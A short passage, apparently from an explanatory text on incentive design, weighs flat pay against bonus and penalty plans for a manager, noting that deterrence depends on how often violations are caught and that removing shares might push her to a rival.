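For this manager, flat pay is clearly safer than the original bonus. Whether it is safer than the redesigned plan depends on how often the company would catch a violation. If violations would almost never be caught, the penalties deter little, and the plan mainly gives her reasons to hide problems. If they would usually be caught, the $575,000 is a strong deterrent that a flat salary lacks.

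Removing her shares as well would eliminate any financial reason for her to rush, but she might then move to a rival developer that offered shares.
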